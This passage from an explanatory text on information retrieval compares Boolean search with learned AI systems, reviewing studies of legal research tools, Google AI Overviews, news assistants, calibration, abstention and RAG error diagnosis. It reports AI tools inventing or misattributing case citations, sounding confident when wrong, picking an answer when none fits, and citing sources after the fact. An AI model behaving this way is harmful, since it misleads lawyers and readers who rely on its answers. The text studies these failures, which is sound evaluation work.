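The narrow Medlars searches performed almost exactly like STAIRS, even though people had indexed the Medlars articles. Medlars users could raise recall to 89 percent by broadening their queries, but then had to look through 500 to 600 articles to find about 135 relevant ones. Salton thought that most users would rather have a short, accurate list, and that lawyers were unusual in needing nearly every relevant document. Searches of the NASA collection did much better than the STAIRS searches, even though the NASA collection was slightly larger. Salton took this as evidence that collection size matters less than Blair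 and Maron believed.

Blair replied that recall figures from different tests are comparable only if the evaluators looked equally hard for missed documents. An evaluator who stops looking early finds few of them and so reports high recall. Blair had already called the Medlars estimates biased and cited Swanson's calculation that another classic test, Cranfield II, may have overlooked about 90 percent of the relevant documents. If the Medlars figures are inflated, STAIRS may have done better than Medlars at the same precision, which would strengthen Salton's defence of STAIRS. Users of both systems would also have missed more than they knew.

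Salton was right that Blair and Maron had not tested manual indexing. Blair acknowledged this in 1996 and argued only that its recall was unlikely to have been much worse than 20 percent. His case had rested partly on the $26 cost of typing each document into STAIRS. By 1996 most documents were created on a computer, and he accepted that full-text search was arguably better than nothing.

Blair also argued that 20 percent recall was a best case for STAIRS, because the searchers knew the collection well and IBM used them to demonstrate the program to customers. But he expected higher recall in newspaper archives when the searcher wants articles about a named person or company, because those articles will almost certainly contain the name. The lawyer looking for cases about drunk guests has no such name to search for, and Blair reports that a separate study by Dabney found similarly poor results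 in databases of court decisions.

Whichever side is right about indexing, the lawyers were wrong about how much they had found. Even if 20 percent recall is normal, as Salton claimed, it is dangerous for someone who believes they have found 75 percent of the relevant documents, though harmless for someone who needs only a few good ones.

### Searching without Boolean operators

Perhaps rule-based searches miss documents because a Boolean query excludes a document for lacking one word. Hersh and Hickam (1995), in *An Evaluation of Interactive Boolean and Natural Language Searching*, compared a Boolean system with two that accept ordinary sentences. One ranked passages by how often they contained the words in the question, giving rare words more weight. The other translated the question into standard medical concepts, so that "high blood pressure" would match "hypertension". Both used formulas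 and word lists that people had written, so neither was a learned system.

Twenty-one medical students searched a medical textbook for answers to 106 questions that doctors had asked in a clinic. Each student used two of the three systems. Average recall was 71 percent for the Boolean system, 75 percent for the word-ranking system and 67 percent for the concept system. None of the differences in recall or precision was statistically significant. The students took about six and a half minutes per question with each system.

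These recall figures are far higher than those for STAIRS, but they come from an easier test. Hersh and Hickam counted only relevant passages that at least one of the searches had found, so a passage that every search missed did not lower any recall score. The comparison can show whether one system found more than another, but not how many relevant passages all three missed.

The study did find one weakness in Boolean search, its inconsistency between searchers. When two students searched for the same question, the recall and precision of their Boolean searches agreed no better than chance, while precision on the other two systems was fairly consistent. A Boolean engine always returns the same documents for the same query, but two people with the same question may write very different queries, so how much a search misses depends heavily on who writes it.

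### Software that learns from reviewers

Lawyers in large cases can now also use technology-assisted review. They mark a small set of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software extends those judgements to the rest. Many of these programs train a classifier on the marked documents, while others rely on rules that experts write. A trained classifier can learn from examples that "unfortunate situation" signals a relevant memo, even if no lawyer thought to search for the phrase.

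Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient*, compared such methods with people reading every document. They used data from the 2009 Legal Track of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a government-sponsored series of tests. Two participating teams did better than manual review on recall, precision and a combined measure called F1:

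F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either ratio is low. The average STAIRS figures, for example, give only 0.32 despite the high precision.

JD Supra's *The Study That Proved AI Can Make The Legal Case*, a trade article, attributes most of the advantage to precision and describes recall as similar for the two methods. It also reports that the manual reviewers, despite reading everything, missed between 20 and 75 percent of the relevant documents, mostly through plain error. The overview of the 2011 Legal Track, as quoted by the e-discovery company CloudNine, concluded that several teams had achieved recall about as high as the available methods could measure, while people read only a fraction of the collection.

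This is good evidence that software can match or beat exhaustive human reading. It is weaker evidence that learned systems beat rule-based ones, because technology-assisted review includes both, and Grossman and Cormack compared it with human readers, not keyword searches. Their results also cannot be compared directly with the 20 percent recall from STAIRS, because the documents, requests and methods of estimating recall were all different.

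A trained classifier can also miss documents without alerting the lawyer, who cannot trace the omission to a missing word. But like learned ranking of web pages, the classifier cannot invent a record.

### True copies of false records

The typical confident error of rule-based retrieval is to omit relevant documents without any sign that they are missing, as happened to the STAIRS lawyers. A search can also mislead by returning an exact copy of a record that is false or out of date. A manager's memo that calls an accident a "difficulty" appears just as the manager wrote it. A Boolean search could also return the opinion that Lexis+ AI cited for the overruled abortion test, and nothing in its text would show the lawyer that the test had been overruled.

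A Boolean search cannot fabricate a case, but it can accurately reproduce a real document that cites a fabricated one. For example, if a lawyer files a brief that cites a fabricated case, a search of court filings for that case's name may return the brief.

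## How often learned systems are wrong, and how sure they sound

A chatbot's false statements are easier to count than the documents a search failed to find, because a competent reader can mark them in the chatbot's answers. Blair and Maron had to estimate by sampling what the STAIRS searches had missed. Marking answers is slow, though, and the error rate depends on which questions the testers asked and what they counted as an error.

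### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues ran the first systematic test of AI research tools sold to lawyers. They publicly registered their 202 questions beforehand so that they could not select the ones the tools had failed. Eighty were general research questions, some from a bar exam course, and 70 concerned law that differs between courts or had recently changed. Another 30 asked for plain facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

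The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and to two tools from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases and statutes, while Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by the company's legal editors. Markers with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another marker, working only from the written criteria, regraded 48 of the answers and gave the same grade to 85 percent of them.

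One wrong answer from Lexis+ AI stated that if a driver cannot produce identification, police may search the places in the car where the driver might have hidden a wallet. It described *Arturo D.*, in which a court had upheld such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*. Both cases are real, but *Lopez* overruled *Arturo D.* A lawyer who only confirmed that *Lopez* existed, or skimmed it for a mention of *Arturo D.*, would have missed the error.

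The markers first decided whether an answer was correct. Any false statement made it incorrect, but a partial answer counted as correct if everything in it was true. They then marked the citations in correct answers only. The table applies these rules to the car search. The first row shows the real answer, and the others are hypothetical.

| Answer | Correct? | Grounded? | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
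| The old rule, citing *Lopez* | No | Not marked | Hallucinated |
| The current rule, citing *Arturo D.* | Yes | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| The current rule, with no citation | Yes | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| A refusal to answer | Refusal | Not marked | Incomplete |
| The current rule, citing *Lopez* | Yes | Grounded | Accurate |

Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 41 or 42 percent (the paper gives both figures) and hallucinated on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on a little over one question in six, about as often as Lexis+ AI. Its rate was this low mainly because it gave incomplete answers to 62 percent of the questions. It answered only 19 percent accurately, so about half of its complete answers were hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. A lawyer deciding whether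 to rely on an answer needs this error rate per complete answer rather than the rate per question.

Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer contains more statements that could be false and takes longer to check. Several of the tool's errors gave the opposite of what a court had decided. One answer described the Nebraska Supreme Court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

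In many other answers, Westlaw's tool repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the text and leaves out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removes citations from the statements most likely to be false.

The tools were more accurate on questions with false premises than on any other type. For example, when asked for a case showing that negligence by officials can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI replied that only intentional interference can, and cited case law. Hallucination rates were slightly higher on questions about particular courts or recent changes, but they were high on general research questions too.

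The researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, which hallucinated on 43 percent of them, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. This supports the claim that searching a legal database helps, but the comparison is not quite fair. GPT-4 had no access to documents, and it was instructed to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which left it less room to express doubt.

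Magesh and colleagues deliberately wrote hard questions to test the sellers' claim that RAG had nearly eliminated hallucinations, and they state that their figures do not estimate the rate in ordinary use. Only the sellers know what lawyers typically ask. If one in ten of a firm's questions were as hard as these, and a tool hallucinated on 33 percent of the hard questions and 2 percent of the rest, its overall rate would be about 5 percent. That would still be well above the 0.6 percent at which the lawyer in the earlier example could reasonably stop checking.

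### Newer tools and newer models

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have since replaced the products in that test. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel that August, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026).

*VLAIR* (2025), by the benchmarking company Vals AI, tested a different set of tools in July 2025: ChatGPT with web search and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Six law firms helped write the 200 research questions, which were typical of everyday practice. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which tool had written them. The legal products scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80 percent. On the quality of their sources, the legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT.

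Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions without generative AI. Their overall score, which combines accuracy, sources and presentation, was 69 percent, against 74 to 78 percent for the software. (LLRX wrongly reports the 69 percent as accuracy alone.) The lawyers received fewer zeros than the software. Vals AI thinks they lost marks because they wrote shorter answers that left out parts of the reference answer. If so, much of the gap comes from incomplete answers, which matter less to someone worried about acting on a false statement.

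The 2024 and 2025 results do not show that hallucinations fell from 33 percent to 20 percent, because the two tests used different questions and products. Vals AI also gave partial credit, so a score of 80 percent does not mean that one answer in five was wrong. Sellers had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication, and Vals AI has a commercial relationship with at least one of them. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders are missing. The test therefore cannot show whether Lexis's and Westlaw's tools have improved.

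Tests that give several models the same task are a better guide to progress, and their results are mixed. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) measured how often models invented academic references. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini invented 45.3 percent of its references, and its successor GPT-5-mini invented 11.4 percent. But while GPT-5-mini was at the low end of the range, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, also a current-generation model at the time, was at the high end, so a buyer could not have relied on the release date to choose between models.

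*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which hallucinated legal citations did not decline consistently. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

The error rate can also vary by location. LLRX describes a study that gave three 2024 models the same legal scenarios set in different cities. Hallucination rates were 45 percent for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. LLRX attributes such gaps to training text that covers major jurisdictions more thoroughly. A lawyer in Sydney who relied on the Los Angeles figure would underestimate the risk by about a quarter.

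### Google's AI Overviews

Most people who read generated answers probably never use a legal research tool. Google places AI Overviews, short summaries written by a version of its Gemini model, above its ordinary search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) puts their audience at 2.5 billion people a month. Each Overview cites web pages, so a tester can check whether those pages support its claims.

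Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 Overviews that appeared. A language model split each Overview into single factual claims, such as a film's release date. It then compared each claim with the full text of the pages the Overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example of a claim | What the cited pages contain |
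|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Vague | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars end around 10:30 p.m. | That time, but for the 2025 ceremony |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | Both 2023 and 2024 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | A loop around the Moon, without entering orbit |
| Omitted | 7.0% | AXS sells Coachella tickets | No mention of AXS |

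"Omitted" means that the sources lack the claim, not that the Overview left something out. The last three labels together make up 11.0 percent of the 98,020 claims. An Overview contained about 13 claims on average, and 58 percent of Overviews had at least one that the cited pages did not support. If unsupported claims were distributed at random, an Overview with 13 claims would have a 78 percent chance of containing at least one, so they evidently cluster in some Overviews.

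An unsupported claim may still be true. AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, even though no cited page mentions it. The study's method also accounts for some of the 11 percent. The researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which supply about one citation in seven. If those sites supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3 percent. For weather and other climate searches, fewer than half the claims had support, mainly because the forecasts on the cited pages had changed by the time the researchers saved the pages.

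The labelling seems reliable. When two people reviewed 100 labels, they changed only two, both of which had been too favourable to the Overview. The main doubt is how far the result applies to other searches. The researchers chose trending searches, half of them about sports, so the study covers few of the obscure questions on which models tend to do worse.

Citing better pages would not necessarily solve the problem, because Xu and colleagues found little relation between the credibility of the sources and how faithfully the Overview reported them. Overviews were most faithful on health, where the cited pages supported 94.8 percent of claims. But a faithful summary can still leave out what the reader most needs. *Does the Citation Matter?* cites an audit of questions about pregnancy and baby care in which the vast majority of Overviews omitted basic medical safeguards. A test that checks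 only the claims an Overview makes cannot detect such omissions.

The New York Times commissioned another study, which measured truth as well as support. The AI company Oumi ran the SimpleQA questions through Google Search. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Overviews were correct 85 percent of the time in October, when they ran on Gemini 2, and 91 percent in February, after Google switched to Gemini 3. GPT-5 got 49 percent of the same questions right in tests by Kalai and colleagues. The Overviews presumably did so much better because they start from web pages, although the models also differ.

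The cited sources did not support the Overviews any better as accuracy improved. Oumi judged the Gemini 3 Overviews more accurate but less trustworthy than the earlier ones, and found that the cited sources supported only 67 percent of their claims. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) reports that more than half of the accurate responses lacked full support. Full support is a strict standard, because an Overview fails it with a single unsupported claim.

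Oumi's breakdown also suggests that having sources that support its claims is a weak sign that an Overview is correct. The sources supported about two-thirds of the claims in Overviews that answered the question correctly, and about half in those that answered it incorrectly. A reader who checked one citation in an incorrect Overview and found that it supported the claim would have learned very little about whether the answer was right.

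Google disputed the study, but *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026) quotes a critic who notes that the company has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures. Oumi's finding that a third of claims lacked support does not contradict the 11 percent that Xu and colleagues found, because the two studies used different searches and checking methods.

### Questions about the news

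*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study organised by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, tested whether AI assistants report the news accurately. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about current affairs.

AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the AI assistants' answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31 percent of answers. Major inaccuracies, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20 percent. An answer could have both problems, so these figures overlap.

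For someone who wants to know whether an answer is true, the 20 percent figure matters more than the 45 percent figure in the headlines. Crediting a correct answer to the wrong broadcaster is a serious problem for the broadcaster, but it matters little to most readers until they try to check the answer.

The assistants also differed widely. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The other three averaged about 35 percent, assuming each assistant answered the same number of questions.

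The BBC had run a smaller test of its own earlier in 2025. The BBC/EBU report describes improvements since then, but warns against comparing its combined results directly with the first study, because many more publishers took part in the second. Its results also cannot be compared with those for AI Overviews, because the journalists judged whole answers and counted faults in sourcing and context, whereas Xu and colleagues checked individual claims against cited pages.

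### How well confidence matches accuracy

An error rate of 9 or 20 percent would be much less of a problem if the wrong answers looked doubtful. Google's standard warning, "AI responses may include mistakes", appears under both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help readers identify the wrong ones.

When a system does attach a probability to each answer, researchers can measure how far the probabilities are off. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

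calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a system rates 80 answers as "95 percent sure" and 68 of them (85 percent) are right. It rates another 20 as "60 percent sure" and 8 of them (40 percent) are right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12 points. The system is overconfident in both groups, but its ratings are still useful, because answers from the second group are four times as likely to be wrong as those from the first.

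Researchers can measure this usefulness separately with a statistic called AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a lower confidence rating than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A score of 1 means the ratings separate right from wrong answers perfectly, and 0.5 means they do no better than chance. In the example, AUROC is about 0.70. Adjusting the numbers, for instance by reading "95 percent" as "85 percent", can often reduce the calibration error, but it can't make ratings with an AUROC of 0.5 useful, because they contain no information about which answers are wrong.

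LLRX describes a study of language models from 2023, including GPT-4, that found no correlation between the confidence they expressed on legal questions and their accuracy. It also cites research suggesting that the later stages of training often make models more overconfident. The 2023 models are now several generations out of date, so the study's result may not hold for their successors.

The problem persisted in 2025, when the BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the news audit listed an over-confident tone among the ways assistants fail. But tone is hard to score, and the list does not show how often each fault occurs.

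The most precise evidence from 2026 concerns a new type of system, the decision model. It is built on a language model, but instead of writing text it returns a probability for each of a fixed set of options. TypeSafe released the first, Jev, in September 2026, and trained it to make its probabilities match outcomes. Demir summarises several early evaluations, which found that decision models do best when the supplied evidence settles the question, but often overstate the probability of the option they rate most likely. Rewording a question can also change how closely their probabilities match outcomes. In one study, Jev's confidence sometimes stayed high even when the researchers supplied no relevant information.

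That last failure is the most serious for anyone using the probabilities to decide what to check, because answers the model has no evidence for still get high probabilities and so don't stand out as guesses.

### Answering when no answer is right

Accuracy tests usually include the right answer among the options, so they cannot show what a model does when it is missing. Demir tested this by modifying CaseHOLD, which takes passages from US court opinions that cite an earlier case, removes the court's summary of what that case decided, and asks the model to choose the missing summary from five options. Demir replaced the right summary with a similar one from another case in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. Every question also had a sixth option, which stated that none of the summaries fitted.

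One passage warns against inventing a remedy merely because it looks better in hindsight, and cites *In re Bernal*. With the true summary removed, the options included a rule about suppressing evidence, another about prison conditions, and the replacement, which concerned claims and remedies that someone failed to pursue in time. All six generative language models in the test chose the replacement, while three of the four decision models chose "none".

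This was typical. When the right summary was missing, the generative models still picked one of the others in 38 to 86 percent of cases. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate and GPT-4o-mini, by far the oldest, had the highest. The decision models ranged from 30 percent for Jev to 61 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Accuracy on the original test was a poor guide to these error rates. Gemini scored 88 percent on that test but picked a wrong summary in more than a third of the cases where none was right.

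Demir's results probably overstate the problem for the strongest models, because most of the generative models were their makers' cheaper products and Demir ran them at the lowest reasoning setting available. But more reasoning might not help. Demir cites AbstentionBench, a collection of twenty datasets, on which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining.

A RAG tool can face the same situation whenever its retriever misses the leading case. The model receives a few real but unsuitable opinions and has to recognise that none of them answers the question. If the retriever failed in this way on one question in five, and the model behaved like those in Demir's test, between 8 and 17 percent of all its answers would cite the wrong case for this reason alone. In those answers, the lawyer would see the retriever's omission only as a wrong citation.

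A model can also answer "none" too often. Jev chose "none" for 26 percent of the questions that did have a right answer, while every generative model did so for fewer than 8 percent. Whether the extra abstentions are worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Jev made about 129 fewer wrong picks than Gemini where the right summary was missing. At the earlier figure of $2,000 for acting on a wrong answer, that would save about $257,000 for a lawyer who checked none of the answers. Jev's roughly 955 needless abstentions would cost less than $29,000, at $30 each for doing the research by hand. The calculation leaves out wrong picks on questions that had a right answer, but the difference between the two totals is large. For a student taking a quiz, who loses as much from a blank as from a wrong answer, Jev's frequent abstentions would be a nuisance.

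The decision models' probabilities for "none" distinguished fairly well between questions with and without a right answer, with AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.89. A law firm could therefore set its own threshold and treat any question with a higher probability of "none" as unanswered. This would let the firm choose its own balance instead of accepting the developer's, which it can't do with a chatbot that writes only prose.

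Products that search the web have also tended to answer when they should have declined. Fortune (2025) reports a Columbia study of AI search tools in which every product except Microsoft's Copilot was more likely to give a wrong answer than to acknowledge its limits. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. In the Vals AI test, ChatGPT sometimes reported that it could not find a particular judgment or law and then answered from memory anyway. A lawyer who reads that notice at least has a reason to doubt the answer.

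Google's search engine also abstains by not showing an Overview. Google has stated that Overviews appear where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Xu and colleagues saw them on 13.7 percent of searches, including 65 percent of those phrased as questions. Across 19 topics, they found no statistically significant relation between how often Overviews appeared and how well supported their claims were. One might expect such a relation if Google's confidence were a good guide, but the result is only weak evidence against Google's claim, because 19 topics are few and Google may judge each search separately. Still, users cannot take the presence of an Overview as a sign that its claims are safe to rely on.

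Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can sometimes identify doubtful answers that the first model states confidently. Demir tried accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model had chosen the same option, and sending every disagreement to a person. This halved the number of wrong citations. In the remaining errors, both models had made the same mistake, and their agreement would make those answers look the safest to the lawyer.

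## Finding the cause of an error

A lawyer can correct a wrong answer without knowing what caused it, but preventing similar errors usually requires finding the cause. How hard that is depends on how much of the system's process, from question to answer, someone can trace.

### Tracing a missed document

Suppose an index holds three short reports:

1. The accident followed a brake failure.
2. The driver reported the accident.
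3. A brake failure caused the incident.

A search for `accident AND brake` returns only report 1. Three entries in the index explain why:

| Word | Reports that contain it |
|---|---|
| accident | 1, 2 |
| brake | 1, 3 |
| incident | 3 |

Report 3 is on the list for "brake" but not on the list for "accident", so the term "accident" excluded it. Searching for `(accident OR incident) AND brake` fixes the error. The program merges the lists for "accident" and "incident" into 1, 2, 3, keeps the reports that are also on the list for "brake", and returns 1 and 3.

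That edit changes one query. The firm might prefer a rule that makes every search for "accident" also find "incident", which could alter other people's results. The index sets strict limits on how. A query that doesn't contain the word "accident" will return exactly what it did before. For any other query, the only reports that can appear or disappear are those containing "incident" but not "accident", which here means report 3. Before switching the rule on, the firm can run every saved query both ways and list the differences:

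| Query | Old results | New results |
|---|---|---|
| `accident AND brake` | 1 | 1, 3 |
| `accident AND driver` | 2 | 2 |
| `brake AND failure` | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| `brake AND NOT accident` | 3 | none |

The last query loses its only result because NOT now excludes incidents too. The changes can be known in advance, though someone still has to judge whether each one is an improvement.

This kind of trace starts from a document that someone knows is missing. The lawyers in the STAIRS study could have explained any single omission this way within minutes, but they did not know which documents they had missed.

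### Four explanations for one false citation

Suppose a chatbot gives a lawyer a citation to a case that does not exist, and the lawyer does not know whether the chatbot searched for documents first. There are at least four possible explanations, and each has to be tested differently.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The training text had little on the subject | Search the training text, and ask similar questions about heavily cited law | Few matches, and better answers where there is more text |
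| The wording pressed the model to name a case | Ask 20 times with the old wording and 20 times with wording that allows "I know of none" | Far fewer invented cases with the new wording |
| Chance in choosing tokens | Ask the identical question in 20 new conversations | The invented case appears in only a few |
| The model misread a document | Ask again without the document, then with a clearer one | The error appears only with the original document |

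The tests need repeated runs because the same question can produce different answers. If the old wording led to an invented case in 14 of 20 runs and the new wording did so in 3 of 20, the wording almost certainly matters, but a result of 10 against 7 could easily be luck.

The tests show what makes an invented case more or less likely, while a trace through the Boolean index shows why a particular report was missing. Several explanations for an invented case can also be true at once. Sparse training text may leave the model with many equally plausible case names, the wording may make a refusal unlikely, and chance may then pick the name. Changing any of these might have prevented the error.

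Users often cannot run every test for the cause of an error, because most developers do not publish their training text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the text for its OLMo models, and its tool OLMoTrace finds passages in it that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that passage, but it does not prove that the passage produced the answer. An invented case name may have no match, and then a lawyer would learn little about why the model produced it.

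The system may also change between the error and the investigation. Magesh and colleagues noticed that Lexis+ AI's answers changed during their study. An outsider could not tell whether LexisNexis had changed its software or its supplier had changed the underlying language model.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can test explanations more directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic examined why its model Claude 3.5 Haiku declines some questions and invents answers to others. The researchers looked for "features", patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

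"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" identifies features that make the model decline to answer by default. Other features, active for familiar names, suppress this default. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked about Michael Batkin, a name the researchers made up. When they changed the activity of these features, the model invented a sport for Batkin. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers altered the suspected cause and the answer changed.

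This mechanism may explain some hallucinations. For example, the model credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with a paper he had not written. The researchers thought his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's refusal to answer, even though it did not know his papers. A chatbot might similarly decline to list the opinions of an obscure judge but invent one for a famous judge.

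That account covers a few examples in one model, and Anthropic reported that its method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. A lawyer also cannot do this kind of work through a chat window. Magesh and colleagues describe why a model hallucinates on one question and not on another as an open problem.

### Following a RAG answer through its stages

A RAG tool is easier to diagnose because separate parts pass documents to one another. Someone who can see what each part received and passed on can ask four questions in order:

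1. Was the right document in the index?
2. Did the retriever find it?
3. Did it reach the model?
4. Did the answer use it?

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a RAG system like those used in industry and found failures at every stage.

Some errors began before any search. Developers usually split documents into short passages, or "chunks", before indexing them. One document explained that the Philippines is prone to typhoons because it faces the Pacific Ocean, where 60 percent of the world's typhoons form. Splitting it put the country's name in one chunk and the explanation in the next, which referred only to "the country". The retriever gave the second chunk a low score, and the system's answer never mentioned the Pacific.

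In another case the chunks were fine, but the question was about two companies' financing and the retriever's top results were all about one of them.

Documents can also get lost after retrieval. Many systems include a reranker, a second model that ranks the retrieved passages and drops the lowest. Leung and colleagues asked a system which of two defendants had received the longer sentence. The retriever found both sentences, eight years for H. Price and four for G. Torres, but the reranker dropped the passage about Price, and the system incorrectly answered Torres.

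Finally, the model can mishandle the information it receives. When asked which of two companies had changed its board first, it dated one change to December 2021 and the other to October 2021, but answered that the December change came first.

Leung and colleagues wrote a program to automate this diagnosis. It starts with the last step, writing the answer, and checks whether the model received enough of the right passages. If it did, the program attributes the error to that step. If not, the program checks whether the reranker dropped passages that the retriever had found. If the reranker did not cause the error, a language model checks whether the key concepts in the question appear in the right chunks. If concepts are missing, the program attributes the error to how the documents were split. Otherwise, it attributes the error to the retriever.

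The system answered 832 of 3,108 English questions wrongly, by the program's count. The program traced 239 of these errors to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to writing the answer. Only 34 consisted mainly of fabricated content, so fixing only fabrication would have left most of the errors in place.

These counts are rough. The researchers also diagnosed 377 errors by hand, and the program chose the same stage as they did for 57.8 percent of them. Choosing retrieval every time would have matched their diagnosis for 43 percent. The program's most common mistake was to attribute an error to the written answer when the researchers attributed it to retrieval.

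Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as the cause. The human annotators chose the earliest stage that had gone wrong. *Doctor-RAG* (2026), a method for repairing RAG systems, similarly looks for the earliest component that makes the answer unrecoverable. For the typhoon question, this means the cause is the chunking. But a better retriever might have identified which country the passage was about, so a developer could reasonably repair either part.

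The share of errors from each cause also varies between systems and types of question. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) examined 200 errors by a RAG system that searches repeatedly and assesses the evidence as it goes. Retrieval accounted for 32.5 percent of them, answer writing for 31 percent, evidence assessment for 24.5 percent and query handling for 12 percent. On a set of trivia questions about obscure facts, retrieval's share rose to 47 percent. *TaSR-RAG* (2026) examined only questions for which the retriever had found the right evidence, and reports that 64.5 percent of the errors it inspected arose after retrieval and reranking. Because of that restriction, the figure does not show whether retrieval usually causes fewer errors than the later steps.

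Customers see much less than developers do. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested listed the documents they had retrieved but did not show which passages the model had received. When asked about a deadline in bankruptcy, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court. The researchers could not tell whether the excerpt given to the model left out this difference or the model failed to account for it.

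Researchers could compare the answers with the documents each tool listed and identify likely causes, often several for the same error. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20 percent of those from Westlaw's tool. Reasoning errors contributed to 28 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 61 percent of Westlaw's. Better search would therefore probably have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw's tool, which often found useful documents but misinterpreted them.

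### Tests with planted faults

Nobody can be certain that the diagnosis of a real error is right. Researchers can instead test a diagnostic method by creating a fault themselves and checking whether the method finds it. *When Failures Propagate* (Pothuru, Setty and Vidra, 2026) applies this approach to RAG systems that search several times before answering.

Such a system might need to find out who directed a film and then where that person was born. If the first search returns the wrong director, the final answer can be wrong even though the second search correctly finds that person's birthplace. The system may also detect the error and recover, so Pothuru and colleagues planted each fault, let the system continue, and diagnosed only the runs that ended in a wrong answer.

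They compared several ways of finding the faulty step:

- A word check, adapted from *Doctor-RAG*, blamed the first step whose documents contained too few of the words in the correct answer.
- A language model read the record of the run and named a step.
- A repair test reran one search on clean documents, left the other steps alone, and checked whether the final answer became correct.
- A second repair test also let the system redo everything after the repaired step.

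In one experiment, the planted faults were missing documents, irrelevant documents, and false or outdated claims added to good documents. The word check found 91 percent of the faults at the first step and none at the second or third, because it assigned 96 percent of all failures to the first step, whatever had gone wrong. Documents from an early search seldom contain the final answer, even when that search has worked correctly.

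The language model and the first repair test found between 25 and 48 percent of the faults at the later steps. Choosing one of the three steps at random would find a third of them. These percentages are imprecise because there were only 36 failures at the second step and 21 at the third, but they give little reason to trust either method to find the cause of a single error.

In another experiment the researchers changed one fact in an otherwise relevant document. For 51 failures caused by a change at the second step, the first repair test was right 59 percent of the time and the language model 49 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The second repair test was right 14 percent of the time. It started with the first step, and redoing everything after that step could also replace the altered document, which would make the first step appear to be the cause. All of these methods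 were given the correct answer, which someone investigating a real error may not have.

### Whether a citation shows where the answer came from

A model can write something it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped cause the model to make it.

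Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and it cites a page that says so. The page supports the answer whether or not it influenced the model, and the reader sees the same sentence and link either way. Some products search for sources only after the model has finished writing, so their citations can lead to pages that support the answer but cannot show what the model based it on.

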